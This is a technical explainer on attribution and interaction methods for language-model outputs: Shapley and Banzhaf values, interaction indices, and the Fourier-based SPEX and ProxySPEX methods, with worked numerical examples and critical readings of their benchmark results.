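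"Never" and "fails" both get positive values, although each lowers the score on its own. Each word gets half of their joint effect of 4. This share of 2 outweighs the individual effect of "never", which is −1, and cancels that of "fails", which is −2. The value of "fails" is therefore just its third of the triple's effect, or 0.33. Adding "fails" to a prompt changes the score by −2, 2 or 3, depending on the prompt, so 0.33 doesn't describe its effect in any particular one.

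The Banzhaf value uses a different average. Instead of restoring words in a random order, we include each of the other words with a probability of one half. Word i then triggers the effect of a set only if the other |S| − 1 words in the set are all present, so

β(i) = Σ_{S∋i} I(S) / 2^{|S|−1}

The Banzhaf values are 0.75 for "never", 0.25 for "fails" and 1.75 for "impress". They add up to 2.75 rather than 3 because each word gets a quarter of the triple's effect, which leaves a quarter unassigned. The unassigned share grows with the size of the set. If ten words have a joint effect, each gets 1/512 of it, and all ten together get about 2%.

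### Two different models with the same Shapley values

The Shapley values don't determine the interactions. We can keep all three values and reverse the sign of the effect between "never" and "fails" from 4 to −4, as long as we also change the single-word effects of "never" from −1 to 3 and of "fails" from −2 to 2. The other four effects stay as they were. This gives a second invented model:

| Words kept | First model | Second model |
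|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| never | −1 | 3 |
| fails | −2 | 2 |
| impress | 2 | 2 |
| never, fails | 1 | 1 |
| never, impress | 0 | 4 |
| fails, impress | 0 | 4 |
| never, fails, impress | 3 | 3 |

The two models have the same Shapley values (0.83, 0.33 and 1.83) and the same Banzhaf values. Yet masking "never" lowers the first model's score from 3 to 0 and raises the second model's score from 3 to 4. In the first model, "never" reverses the meaning of "fails". In the second, each word counts as praise on its own, but the two partly cancel each other when they appear together.

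The same method works for any prompt. We can choose every effect of order 2 or higher freely, then adjust the single-word effects to restore the Shapley values. In a ten-word prompt, we can choose 1,013 of the 1,023 AND effects this way. So we can't tell from Shapley values alone whether a model uses interactions, how large they are, or what sign they have.

### The best fit with one score per word

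Shapley and Banzhaf values are also the answers to a fitting problem. Suppose we want a surrogate that uses only a constant c and one score a_i per word. We choose them to minimise the weighted squared error

Σ_S μ(S) · (v(x_S) − c − Σ_{i∈S} a_i)²

where μ(S) is the weight of each masked state. As Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, explain, equal weights give the Banzhaf values. The Shapley values come from the weights

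μ(S) ∝ (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)]

together with a requirement that the surrogate match the full and fully masked prompts exactly. In a ten-word prompt, a masked state that keeps one or nine words then has 70 times the weight of one that keeps five. This moves weight away from half-masked text, but as much of it goes to prompts with one word left as to prompts with one word missing.

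For the first model, the best equal-weight fit uses the Banzhaf values and a constant of −1, and its R² over the eight masked states is 0.41. The Shapley values do worse, with an R² of −0.16, because they match the scores of the fully masked and unmasked prompts exactly but leave large errors on the partly masked ones. The surrogate with three AND effects and a constant reached 0.78 on the same scores. The phrase is an extreme case, built around one strong interaction, but it shows that values that add up exactly to the full score can predict the masked prompts' scores less accurately than using their average for every prompt.

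LIME fits the same kind of linear surrogate to randomly masked versions of the input and gives more weight to the versions that resemble the original. KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, uses the Shapley weights instead.

LASSO, another common choice, adds an L1 penalty to the squared error, which sets small token scores to exactly zero. If we fit it to all eight scores with equal weights, the penalty moves every Banzhaf value towards zero by the same amount. If that amount is 0.25, the token scores become 0.5 for "never", 1.5 for "impress" and 0 for "fails". The explanation then omits "fails", even though it is part of the largest interaction in the phrase and masking it would cut the score from 3 to 0.

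LASSO misses interactions here because the list of terms doesn't include pairs of words. If we add a term for each pair, LASSO can find interactions, and Tsai and colleagues use it for that purpose.

### Fourteen methods, one formula

Some attribution methods use gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and others pass scores backwards through the network layer by layer. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, bring fourteen of them under one formula. Their approach starts from the earlier Taylor series around the baseline, in which each AND effect I(S) is a sum of terms. Each method's score is then a weighted sum of these effects:

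a_i = Σ_S w_{i,S} I(S)

The methods differ in the weights. Occlusion masks one word at a time and records how much the score falls. Every interaction that involves the word disappears, so the word gets the whole of each effect:

a_i = Σ_{S∋i} I(S)

For the first model this gives 3 for "never", 3 for "fails" and 2 for "impress". The total is 8 rather than 3, because the formula counts each pair's effect twice and the triple's effect three times. The numbers are still useful, since each one is exactly the effect on the score of masking that word alone, but we can't work out from them what masking two words would do.

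Integrated Gradients splits each Taylor term according to the powers of its variables. If κ_i is the power of variable i in a term, and I(κ) is the size of that term, then

a_i = Σ_{κ: κ_i>0} [κ_i / Σ_j κ_j] · I(κ)

Integrated Gradients gives two thirds of the term a²b to a and one third to b, whereas the Shapley value gives each half. The two methods give the same scores if no variable appears with a power above 1. Masked scores alone don't determine those powers, so Integrated Gradients needs the network's gradients between the baseline and the actual input.

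Gradient×Input multiplies each input variable by the network's gradient with respect to that variable, measured at the actual input. Its scores can therefore include interactions that appear when the network is expanded around the baseline. Suppose a network computes ab, with both inputs equal to 1 and both baselines equal to 0. The expansion around the baseline has no first-order terms, but Gradient×Input still gives each variable a score of 1. Deng and colleagues use this expansion, yet say that the method keeps only the first-order term of each variable and so leaves out interactions. Their description works for an expansion around the actual input, apart from a change of sign.

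Deng and colleagues then propose three conditions for a fair method. It should account for nearly all of the Taylor terms, never give part of an effect to a variable outside the set that produces it, and distribute each effect exactly once. Six of the fourteen methods meet all three conditions, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Occlusion breaks the last condition by counting interactions repeatedly. When researchers mask a whole patch of an image, occlusion can also credit a pixel with interactions that involve only its neighbours. The same can happen in text if an analyst masks a phrase and gives the phrase's score to every word in it.

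Deng and colleagues checked the formulas against the real output of seven methods on small models trained on handwritten digits, and the average errors were below 3%. However, they used only first- and second-order terms, and their baseline was a randomly perturbed copy of the input. If the perturbations were small, higher-order terms would hardly matter. Replacing a word with a mask token is a much larger change, so we can't infer much from this check about how well a second-order formula would work on a language model.

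They also caution that a method can satisfy all three conditions without being ideal. For example, Shapley values satisfy every condition on both of the invented models, but a reader still can't use them to tell the models apart.

### Stopping at pairs

Interaction indices are a compromise between one score per word and a full list of effects. The analyst chooses a maximum order, and the index scores every set of words up to that size. Ten words with a maximum order of 2 get 55 scores.

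The effects of larger sets then have to go somewhere, and the indices disagree about where. For single-word scores, four conditions leave only the Shapley value:

- If the score is a weighted sum of two functions, each word's value is the same weighted sum of its values for those functions.
- Words that always have the same influence get the same value.
- A word that never changes the score gets zero.
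- The values add up to the total change in score.

Once pairs have scores too, the corresponding conditions no longer single out one answer, so every index needs a further rule.

The Shapley interaction index averages a set's joint effect over different contexts. "Never" and "fails" have a joint effect of 4 when "impress" is masked and 5 when it is present, so the pair gets 4.5. In terms of AND effects, the formula is

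Σ_{T⊇S} I(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1)

In this index, the single words keep their Shapley values, which already include a share of every interaction. The pair scores then include the interactions again, so the total comes to 7.5. This breaks the condition that the values add up to the change in score.

Shapley-Taylor avoids this double counting. Sets below the maximum order keep their plain AND effects, and sets at the maximum order ℓ share everything above it. Each set of ℓ words gets

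Σ_{T⊇S} I(T) / C(|T|, ℓ)

The phrase has three pairs, so each one gets a third of the triple's effect.

Tsai and colleagues propose Faith-Shap, which extends the fitting problem above. It fits a score for every set up to order ℓ, using the Shapley weights and the same exact match at the two ends. They prove that this is the only index from such a weighted fit that satisfies all four conditions. Its formula is

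I(S) + (−1)^{ℓ−|S|} · [|S| / (ℓ + |S|)] · C(ℓ, |S|) · Σ_{T⊃S, |T|>ℓ} [C(|T| − 1, ℓ) / C(|T| + ℓ − 1, ℓ + |S|)] · I(T)

For our phrase, ℓ is 2 and the only larger set is the triple, whose effect is 1. The coefficient on that effect is −(1/3) · 2 · (1/4) = −1/6 for a single word and (1/2) · 1 · 1 = 1/2 for a pair. Faith-Shap therefore adds 1/2 to each of the three pairs and subtracts 1/6 from each of the three words, which distributes 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 in total.

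| | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0.83 | −1 | −1.17 |
| fails | 0.33 | −2 | −2.17 |
| impress | 1.83 | 2 | 1.83 |
| never, fails | 4.5 | 4.33 | 4.5 |
| never, impress | −0.5 | −0.67 | −0.5 |
| fails, impress | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Total | 7.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Share of the triple's effect per word | 1/3 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Share of the triple's effect per pair | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

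Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both show that "fails" counts against the sentence and that "never" reverses that effect. Used as surrogates, both fit the eight scores well, with an R² of 0.991 for Faith-Shap and 0.981 for Shapley-Taylor, compared with 0.41 for the best fit with one score per word. Faith-Shap is off by 1/6 on each of the six partly masked prompts. Shapley-Taylor is exact for single words but off by 1/3 on each pair.

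The two indices can differ much more than this. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, any group of at least two people earns 1 unit per member, minus 0.1 for every pair in the group, and one person alone earns nothing. With 11 people, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the payoff rule. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because nobody earns anything alone, and each pair +0.1. A reader would wrongly conclude from the Shapley-Taylor scores that each pair adds to the group's earnings, when the rule subtracts 0.1 for each pair.

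If the cost per pair rises to 0.2, all 11 people together earn 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. Everyone's Shapley value is 0, and so are all the Shapley-Taylor scores, even though a group of five would earn 3. Faith-Shap still gives 0.95 per person and −0.191 per pair. Tsai and colleagues chose the example to favour their index. Shapley-Taylor's single scores do correctly describe what one person earns alone, but we rarely want to know about a prompt with only one unmasked word.

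### Pairs in a real film review

Tsai and colleagues also applied the indices to a BERT model that classifies film reviews. They used the probability of a positive verdict as the score and masked words by deleting them. The model gives a review beginning "I have Never forgot this movie" a 99.2% chance of being positive. Faith-Shap assigns −0.163 to "Never", −0.254 to "forgot" and +0.818 to the pair, so the two negative words together contribute about +0.4. This is similar to the pattern in the invented scores for "never" and "fails".

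The review has 16 words, so it has 65,536 masked states. Tsai and colleagues ran the model on 4,000 of them and fitted the scores with LASSO. The other two indices find the same pair, with scores of 1.077 and 1.166. Both scores exceed 1, the largest possible change in a probability, because the pair score must also offset the negative effects of the separate words.

Estimates like these have some error. For "only good" in a negative review, the paper gives a Faith-Shap score of −0.375 in one table and −0.243 in another, perhaps because the two came from different samples of masks. Both scores are negative, but the second decimal place isn't very reliable.

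Faith-Shap needed fewer model runs than the other indices because regression uses every masked score to estimate every effect. On 15-word reviews, it took about 890 runs to reach a set level of accuracy for the pair scores, compared with about 2,800 for Shapley-Taylor and 4,000 for the Shapley interaction index. Covering every masked state would have taken 32,768 runs.

SHAP-IQ is a sampling method for estimating such indices. It applies to any index that averages a set's joint effect over contexts, with weights that depend only on how many words are in the set and in the context. This includes the Shapley interaction index and the highest-order scores of Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap. The Python package shapiq includes SHAP-IQ and other estimators. It takes a function that scores masked inputs, an index and a maximum order, and returns scores for single variables and for sets. For short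 inputs, it can also calculate the indices exactly from all the masked states.

The AND-OR search has no maximum interaction order. If eight words mattered only together, it could represent their effect as a single interaction of order 8. An index of order 2 would spread that effect over 28 pairs and, with Faith-Shap, eight single words as well. If a model's real interactions are mostly pairs, the index gives a more compact description and the analyst has fewer choices to make.

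### When one score per word is the better choice

Shapley values avoid the biggest ambiguity in the AND-OR method. An OR effect enters the score when the first word in its set arrives, and every word is equally likely to be first. So the Shapley value divides OR effects equally too:

φ(i) = Σ_{S∋i} [I_and(S) + I_or(S)] / |S|

The earlier complaint about terrible service and awful food had four exact AND-OR explanations. The Shapley value of "terrible" is 2 − 2/2 = 1 in the AND-only version, 2/2 = 1 in the OR-only version, and −4 + 4/2 + 6/2 = 1 in the perverse one. It is also 1 in the half-and-half version. Two analysts who disagreed completely about the interactions would therefore report the same Shapley values if they used the same masked scores.

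Shapley values are also much less sensitive to noise. In the earlier ten-word example, independent noise of 0.05 in each score grew to 1.6 in the AND effect of all ten words. In a Shapley value, it shrinks to about 0.01 because averaging over many masked states cancels most of it. A small Shapley value may therefore be more trustworthy than a much larger high-order interaction.

How much computation we save by giving each token one score depends on which score we want. Occlusion takes 11 runs for a ten-word prompt and 1,001 for a prompt of 1,000 words. Gradient×Input takes one forward and one backward pass, whatever the length. Exact Shapley values save little, because they need the model's scores for all 1,024 masked states of a ten-word prompt, the same as a complete list of AND effects. Once we have those scores, calculating the interactions takes very little extra computation. Rough estimates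 of Shapley values take fewer runs, but according to Chen, Lou and colleagues, accurate ones can still take thousands.

Single scores are also easier to read, and not only because the list is shorter. In a scathing review that Tsai and colleagues analysed, "appalling" gets −0.251, "waste" gets −0.345, and the pair "appalling waste" gets +0.257. The pair's value is positive because the two words overlap, so together they lower the model's score by only about 0.34 rather than 0.6. Someone glancing at the list might instead think that the model treats the phrase as praise. An OR interaction could express the overlap more directly, but then the reader has to understand two kinds of interaction.

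Sometimes the interactions add almost nothing, as in the earlier ten-word prompt whose score rose in nearly a straight line. Ten scores, one per word, are the better explanation there. To check whether interactions matter, we can first fit one score per word and measure the error on masked prompts that we didn't use in the fit. A large error means that single scores leave something out, but it doesn't show which words interact.

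### Which explanations work better in practice?

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) compares three kinds of explanation for language models: scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of spans (short stretches of text). The tests include BART, an older language model, on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The explanations come from Shapley values, attention weights and Integrated Gradients.

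*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports results on four properties. Span pairs did best on three of them:

- agreement with the parts of the text that human annotators marked as important
- simulatability, or how well the explanation helps someone predict the model's output
- complexity, or how simple the explanation is

Single-token scores did better on comprehensiveness, which measures faithfulness by how much the model's output changes when the highlighted tokens are removed. The two works use the same framework and kinds of explanation, so their results don't independently confirm each other.

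Span pairs have a smaller advantage in agreeing with people than it first appears. In the 2024 results, the best span-pair explanation scored 78.26% for picking out the tokens that annotators had marked, but only 57.40% for joining them into the right pairs, and finding those pairs is the reason for using interactions at all.

The comprehensiveness result also needs careful interpretation because, to compare the three kinds fairly, the framework matches the number of tokens and flattens each interaction into a plain list of tokens. If an explanation assigns a large joint effect to "never" and "fails", the test uses only the two words. It can show that single scores choose better words to remove, but not whether an interaction correctly predicts that removing either word would reverse the verdict. Testing that would require comparing the predicted and actual scores for each masked prompt,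 as Kang and colleagues do with SPEX.

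## Can interactions be found in long prompts?

Listing every interaction in a 100-word prompt would take 2^100 model runs. Even with a limit of five words per interaction, there would be about 79 million candidates. SPEX and ProxySPEX run the model on a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of masked prompts, then search the scores for the largest Fourier terms, which can work only if few terms are large.

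### From Fourier terms to AND effects

A Fourier coefficient F(S) is an average over all masked prompts, in which a score gets a minus sign if the prompt keeps an odd number of the words in S. We can work out the coefficients for "never" and "fails" from the four invented scores with "impress" masked, which were 0 for neither word, −1 for "never", −2 for "fails" and 1 for both:

- constant: (0 − 1 − 2 + 1)/4 = −0.5
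- never: (0 + 1 − 2 − 1)/4 = −0.5
- fails: (0 − 1 + 2 − 1)/4 = 0
- never and fails: (0 + 1 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1

To rebuild a score, we reverse the sign of each coefficient whose set contains an odd number of the words present, then add all the coefficients. With both words present, this gives −0.5 + 0.5 − 0 + 1 = 1.

The coefficient for "fails" is 0 because its effects cancel out on average. Adding "fails" lowers the score by 2 when "never" is masked and raises it by 2 when "never" is present.

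To convert to AND effects, let z_i be 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is masked. The parity function for a set T is the product of (1 − 2z_i) over the words in T. Multiplying this out gives one AND term for each subset S of T, with weight (−2)^{|S|}. Collecting the terms for each S gives the formula that Kang and colleagues use:

I(S) = (−2)^{|S|} Σ_{T⊇S} F(T)

For the pair, this is 4 × 1 = 4. For "never", it is −2 × (−0.5 + 1) = −1, and for "fails", it is −2 × (0 + 1) = −2. These are the AND effects we found earlier.

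Butler and colleagues derive a similar formula for OR effects:

I_or(S) = −(−2)^{|S|} Σ_{T⊇S} (−1)^{|T|} F(T)

A Fourier surrogate can give us an AND-only explanation, or an OR-only one that treats the whole score as a sum of OR effects. The formulas for these explanations don't determine the mixture of AND and OR effects that Zhang's group looks for.

Shapley values use only the coefficients of odd order:

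φ(i) = −2 Σ_{T∋i, |T| odd} F(T)/|T|

Here "never" gets 1 and "fails" gets 0, and the pair's coefficient doesn't affect either value. For example, the two invented models with identical Shapley values differ, apart from the constant, only in the Fourier coefficient of "never" and "fails", which is 1.125 in the first model and −0.875 in the second.

### What averaging does to noise

Each coefficient averages all 2^n scores, so independent noise shrinks by a factor of √(2^n). With ten words and noise of 0.05 in each score, the noise in each coefficient is about 0.0016. For the AND effects of the same prompt, the noise ranges from 0.07 for a single word to 1.6 for all ten.

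Part of this difference is only scale. To convert the coefficient of all ten words into an AND effect, we multiply it by 1,024, which brings the noise back to 1.6. The noise does fall for low-order effects when the higher-order coefficients are small enough to drop. The AND effect of a pair is then four times one coefficient, so its noise is about 0.006 instead of 0.1.

The coefficients we drop can still matter. For all three words of "never fails to impress", the Fourier coefficients are:

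| Words | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| none (constant) | 0.375 |
| never | −0.375 |
| fails | −0.125 |
| impress | −0.875 |
| never, fails | 1.125 |
| never, impress | −0.125 |
| fails, impress | 0.125 |
| never, fails, impress | −0.125 |

If we drop the coefficient of the triple, the AND effect of "never" and "fails" becomes 4 × 1.125 = 4.5 instead of 4, which is the average of their joint effects with and without "impress". A truncated Fourier surrogate therefore tends to describe how words interact on average across masked prompts, rather than only when all other words are masked. The errors grow with order, and dropping a fifth-order coefficient of only 0.01 can change an AND effect by 0.32.

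The fit is easy to control because R² is the sum of the squared coefficients we keep divided by the sum of all the squared coefficients, with the constant left out of both sums. Keeping only the coefficients for "impress" and for the pair "never" and "fails" gives an R² of 0.91. The earlier surrogate, with three AND effects and a constant, reached 0.78, but its effects had not been refitted.

### How SPEX searches without trying every set

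SPEX first chooses its masks so that the Fourier coefficients add together in groups. We can picture b switches, each controlling a random half of the words. All words start masked, and turning on a switch flips each of its words between masked and present. With b = 8, the 256 combinations of switches give up to 256 different masked prompts.

A Fourier transform of those 256 scores gives 256 sums of the coefficients we want. Each coefficient corresponds to a set of words, and two coefficients fall into the same sum if each switch controls an odd number of words in both sets or an even number in both. In a 100-word prompt, each sum contains 2^92 coefficients. If nearly all the coefficients are close to zero, many sums will contain only one large coefficient.

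Suppose a prompt has four words and two switches. One switch controls words 1 and 2, and the other controls words 2 and 3. Each switch controls one word of the set {1, 3} and one word of the set {2}, so F({1, 3}) and F({2}) fall into the same sum. If F({1, 3}) is 3, F({2}) is 0.2, and the other two coefficients in the sum are zero, we observe 3.2 but can't tell from it how much each set contributed.

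To find out, we run the same masks again with one word flipped in all of them. Kang and colleagues call this a shift. Flipping a word reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set contains it and leaves the others alone:

| Word flipped in every mask | Sum |
|---|---|
| none | 3.2 |
| 1 | −2.8 |
| 2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | −2.8 |
| 4 | 3.2 |

The sign changes for words 1 and 3, so the large coefficient belongs to {1, 3}. We can also estimate its size by undoing the sign changes and averaging the four shifted sums. This gives 2.9, which is closer to 3 than the original 3.2.

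Flipping one word at a time would require 1,000 shifts of every mask for a 1,000-word prompt, so SPEX flips groups of words instead. A change of sign then means the set contains an odd number of words from the group. SPEX chooses the groups using a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications. Such codes add check bits to a message so that a receiver can repair a limited number of errors.

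In SPEX, the message is a list of ones and zeros that marks which words belong to the set. The signs of the shifted sums supply the check bits. We never observe the message itself, so SPEX fills it with zeros and lets the decoder correct them. Each word in the set counts as an error, as does each sign that other coefficients have reversed. Decoding works if there are at most t errors. Kang and colleagues set t to 5, so a set of three words allows two wrong signs and a set of five allows none. If decoding fails, SPEX tries other likely patterns of signs, starting with the values closest to zero, whose signs are least certain.

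Some sums will still contain several large coefficients, so SPEX uses three independent sets of switches. Two coefficients that share a sum in one set are unlikely to share a sum in the others. Once SPEX identifies a coefficient, it subtracts it from every sum that contains it, across all three sets. This often leaves a single large coefficient in a sum that SPEX couldn't decode before. SPEX repeats this process, a form of message passing, until it can't decode any more coefficients.

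### How many runs it takes

With C independent sets of switches, SPEX needs about

C · 2^b · t · log₂ n

model runs. In the main experiments, C is 3, b is 8 and t is 5. For 1,000 words, the formula gives about 38,000 runs. The actual number is 43,008, because BCH codes come in fixed sizes and the unshifted masks count too.

Prompt length has little effect on the number of runs. A 100-word prompt needs 31,488 runs, and one ten times as long needs only 37% more, although each run takes longer. The number of important interactions affects it much more. If there are too many for the sums to separate, b has to rise, and each increase of 1 doubles the number of runs. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the interactions are not sparse. They leave a theoretical analysis to future work, and report that the earlier algorithm they built SPEX on failed on all their problems until they modified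 it.

### Tests on reviews and questions

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three kinds of text:

- Sentiment: 160 film reviews of 8 to 2,047 words, classified by a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, with each word as a variable.
- HotpotQA: 100 questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, with each sentence of the articles as a variable.
- DROP: 100 questions that require counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage, with each word of the passage as a variable.

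Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the questions. Each example's R² compares the surrogate with the model on 10,000 random masks. The table shows the average R² for some of the length groups and the number of Fourier terms that SPEX found. Of the three tested methods that give each variable a single score, Banzhaf values fitted best or tied for best in every row.

| Text and length | SPEX | Banzhaf | SHAP | Terms in SPEX |
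|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 370 |
| Sentiment, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 | 114 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | 82 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 77 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | −5.29 | 57 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 108 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | 73 |

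The headline gain of about 20% matches the result for reviews of 128 to 255 words, where R² rises by 0.19. Elsewhere the gain ranges from 0.04 to 0.49. For longer texts, the gain is usually smaller and the surrogate leaves more of the score unexplained. For the longest reviews, which have more than 1,000 words, the surrogate has 82 terms and leaves 29% of the variation unexplained.

The perfect result for short reviews is weak evidence that SPEX can predict outputs for masks it hasn't seen. A ten-word review has only 1,024 masked states, far fewer than the 16,128 runs in SPEX's budget, so SPEX had probably already seen most of the test masks. The longer reviews do test prediction, because two random masks of 100 words will almost never be the same.

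SHAP's negative values are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because Shapley values aren't designed to predict the scores of half-masked prompts. Banzhaf values are the fairer comparison.

Exhaustive methods still do slightly better on some short texts. One such method, Faith-Banzhaf, resembles Faith-Shap but gives every mask equal weight. On reviews of 16 to 31 words, it reached 0.98 with sets of up to three words, compared with 0.97 for SPEX. On HotpotQA examples with 16 to 31 sentences, it reached 0.72 and SPEX reached 0.67. But its running time grows so quickly with length that Kang and colleagues could not use it on the longer texts.

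### Human-marked sentences and a trolley problem

People have marked the sentences needed to answer each HotpotQA question. For each example, Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions and measured what share of the sentences in each interaction were marked. The average share was higher for SPEX than for Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, whatever the number of training masks. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction SPEX found contained exactly the three marked sentences.

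*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the human labels are a flat list, whereas SPEX returns logical combinations. This is a serious problem for the test, because a method could score perfectly by listing important sentences one at a time, without finding any interactions between them. A "combination" that contains only one marked sentence scores the full 1, while one that joins two marked sentences to an irrelevant third scores 2/3.

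Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a wrong answer. In their version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from five people tied to the track, and pulling the lever might strain your muscles because you haven't stretched. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had to say whether it is true that you should not pull the lever. It wrongly answered "False" 92.1% of the time.

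The score was the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". SHAP gave the most negative values to the two appearances of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both appearances of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model is responding to the familiar version of the puzzle, in which pulling the lever saves five people. That seems plausible, but the interaction shows only that these words together lower the score. Rewriting the puzzle with a cart and a switch would test the explanation more directly.

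Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative effects to many words in the sentence about stretching, even though that sentence is a reason not to pull the lever. Removing it raised accuracy to 20.8%. SPEX had helped identify a useful edit, although the model still got most answers wrong.

### ProxySPEX replaces the designed masks with decision trees

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. Butler and colleagues, who presented ProxySPEX at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, reduce the number by training a cheap stand-in for the language model. The method has four steps:

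1. Mask random subsets of the prompt and record the model's score for each.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict those scores.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest.
4. If it improves the fit on held-out masks, estimate the chosen coefficients again by regression on the original scores.

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether "never" is present, and each path through the tests ends in a predicted score. Gradient boosting trains each new tree to correct the errors left by the earlier trees. One path can test for several words, so a tree can represent interactions between them.

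We can calculate a tree's coefficients from the bottom up. Suppose a tree splits first on "never" and then on "fails", and predicts our four invented scores. If "never" is masked, the scores are 0 without "fails" and −2 with it. This branch's constant is their average, −1, and its coefficient for "fails" is half the change in score when "fails" is masked, which is 1. If "never" is present, the scores are −1 without "fails" and 1 with it, so the constant is 0 and the coefficient for "fails" is −1.

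To combine the branches, we average their matching coefficients and take half their differences:

- constant: (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5
- fails: (1 − 1)/2 = 0
- never: (−1 − 0)/2 = −0.5
- never and fails: (1 − (−1))/2 = 1

These are the coefficients we calculated directly from the scores. When there are many trees, we add up their coefficients. The calculation uses only the trees, so we don't need to run the language model again.

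### Do large interactions come with smaller ones?

Trees work well if interactions are hierarchical, meaning that an important set of words usually has important subsets. Butler and colleagues measure this with the direct subset rate. They take the sets of words with the k largest Fourier coefficients and, for each set, find what share of the subsets made by removing one word are also among those k sets. They then average these shares, counting the share as 1 for the constant term, which has no words to remove.

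For "never fails to impress", the four largest coefficients belong to the constant, the single words "never" and "impress", and the pair "never" and "fails". The constant counts as 1. Each single word also counts as 1, because removing it leaves the constant, which is on the list. The pair counts as 1/2, because "never" is on the list but "fails" is not. The rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4, or 87.5%.

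The rate was consistently above 80% in 20 film reviews and 20 image captions. That alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rate could be exactly 80% even if none of the pairs had an important subset. This would happen if the 100 largest terms were the constant, 79 single words and 20 pairs made entirely of other words.

Butler and colleagues ruled this out with a stricter test, which checked whether we could build each set one word at a time while keeping every intermediate set on the list. We could for nearly all the sets. The strictest version requires every subset to be on the list. The share of sets that passed it fell as the list grew, but was still high.

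Some of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier basis. Suppose a score is 8 when three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. It has only one AND effect, but eight Fourier coefficients of size 1, one for every subset of the three words. These coefficients look perfectly hierarchical, even though no word or pair has any effect without the rest. A high rate therefore means that trees are likely to work, but it doesn't show that the model builds complex interactions out of simpler ones.

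Parity is the opposite case. If the score depends only on whether an odd or even number of five words are present, knowing whether one of them is present doesn't help predict the score, so splitting on that word first doesn't improve a tree's predictions. In simulations with ten random five-variable parities, boosted trees did badly even though the function was sparse.

### Fewer runs, and a stronger comparison

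Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on the same three text tasks and on matching images with captions. The reviews and DROP passages had 256 to 512 words, and the HotpotQA examples had 64 to 128 sentences. According to the main text, versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters answered the questions, but according to the appendix, it was the same 3-billion-parameter model that Kang and colleagues used.

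On reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about ten times fewer runs. It was only about three times faster on reviews and five times faster on captions, partly because fitting the trees takes time. Keeping about 200 of the trees' Fourier coefficients gave essentially the same faithfulness as keeping all of them.

They also compared both methods with LASSO, which gave each variable one score. They gave every method between 2n·log₂ n and 8n·log₂ n runs and measured R² on 1,000 new masks per example. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO on average across the datasets. LASSO soon stopped improving as the number of runs grew, which we would expect if the remaining error comes from interactions.

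SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the larger budgets. For a prompt with 100 sentences, the largest budget is about 5,300 runs, but SPEX needs 31,488 for b = 8. So it could use only b = 5 and would have to sort all the coefficients into 32 sums instead of 256. If runs are scarce, a simple method that ignores interactions can therefore beat one designed to find them.

The results were similar when Butler and colleagues used each method to choose the inputs whose removal would change the output most. ProxySPEX beat LASSO on all the datasets, while SPEX beat it only on reviews.

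ProxySPEX can also use parts of the network as its variables. Butler and colleagues took three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a time, switched off random subsets of their 96 attention heads, and recorded the model's accuracy on history questions. After 5,000 runs, keeping the heads that ProxySPEX selected gave higher accuracy on other questions than keeping those that LASSO selected. Switching off heads is closer to the mechanism than masking words, but this experiment explains accuracy across many questions rather than the confidence behind one answer.

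### What the reader gets

Even ProxySPEX needs thousands of runs for one explanation. Its budget for a 256-word review ranges from 4,096 to 16,384 runs, and changing a word of the prompt means starting again. Butler and colleagues warn that the interactions may not represent the model's reasoning if the trees predict the model poorly.

The output is also hard to read. A positive Fourier coefficient for "never" and "fails" means that, on average, the score is higher when both words are present or both are masked than when only one is present. Few people would find that a natural explanation. Converting to AND effects makes a single pair easier to read, but a Fourier term of order 3 contributes to seven AND effects, so 200 such terms could produce as many as 1,400. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reading interactions by hand is slow and call for better ways to visualise them.

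### New methods in 2026

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which also trains boosted trees on masked scores. It calculates Shapley or Banzhaf interaction indices directly from the trees, without first calculating Fourier terms. The Fourier calculation can grow as 4^d for trees of depth d, so it is slow for deep trees. In tests on CLIP, a model that matches images and text, ProxySPEX took about ten times as long as ProxySHAP's faster version.

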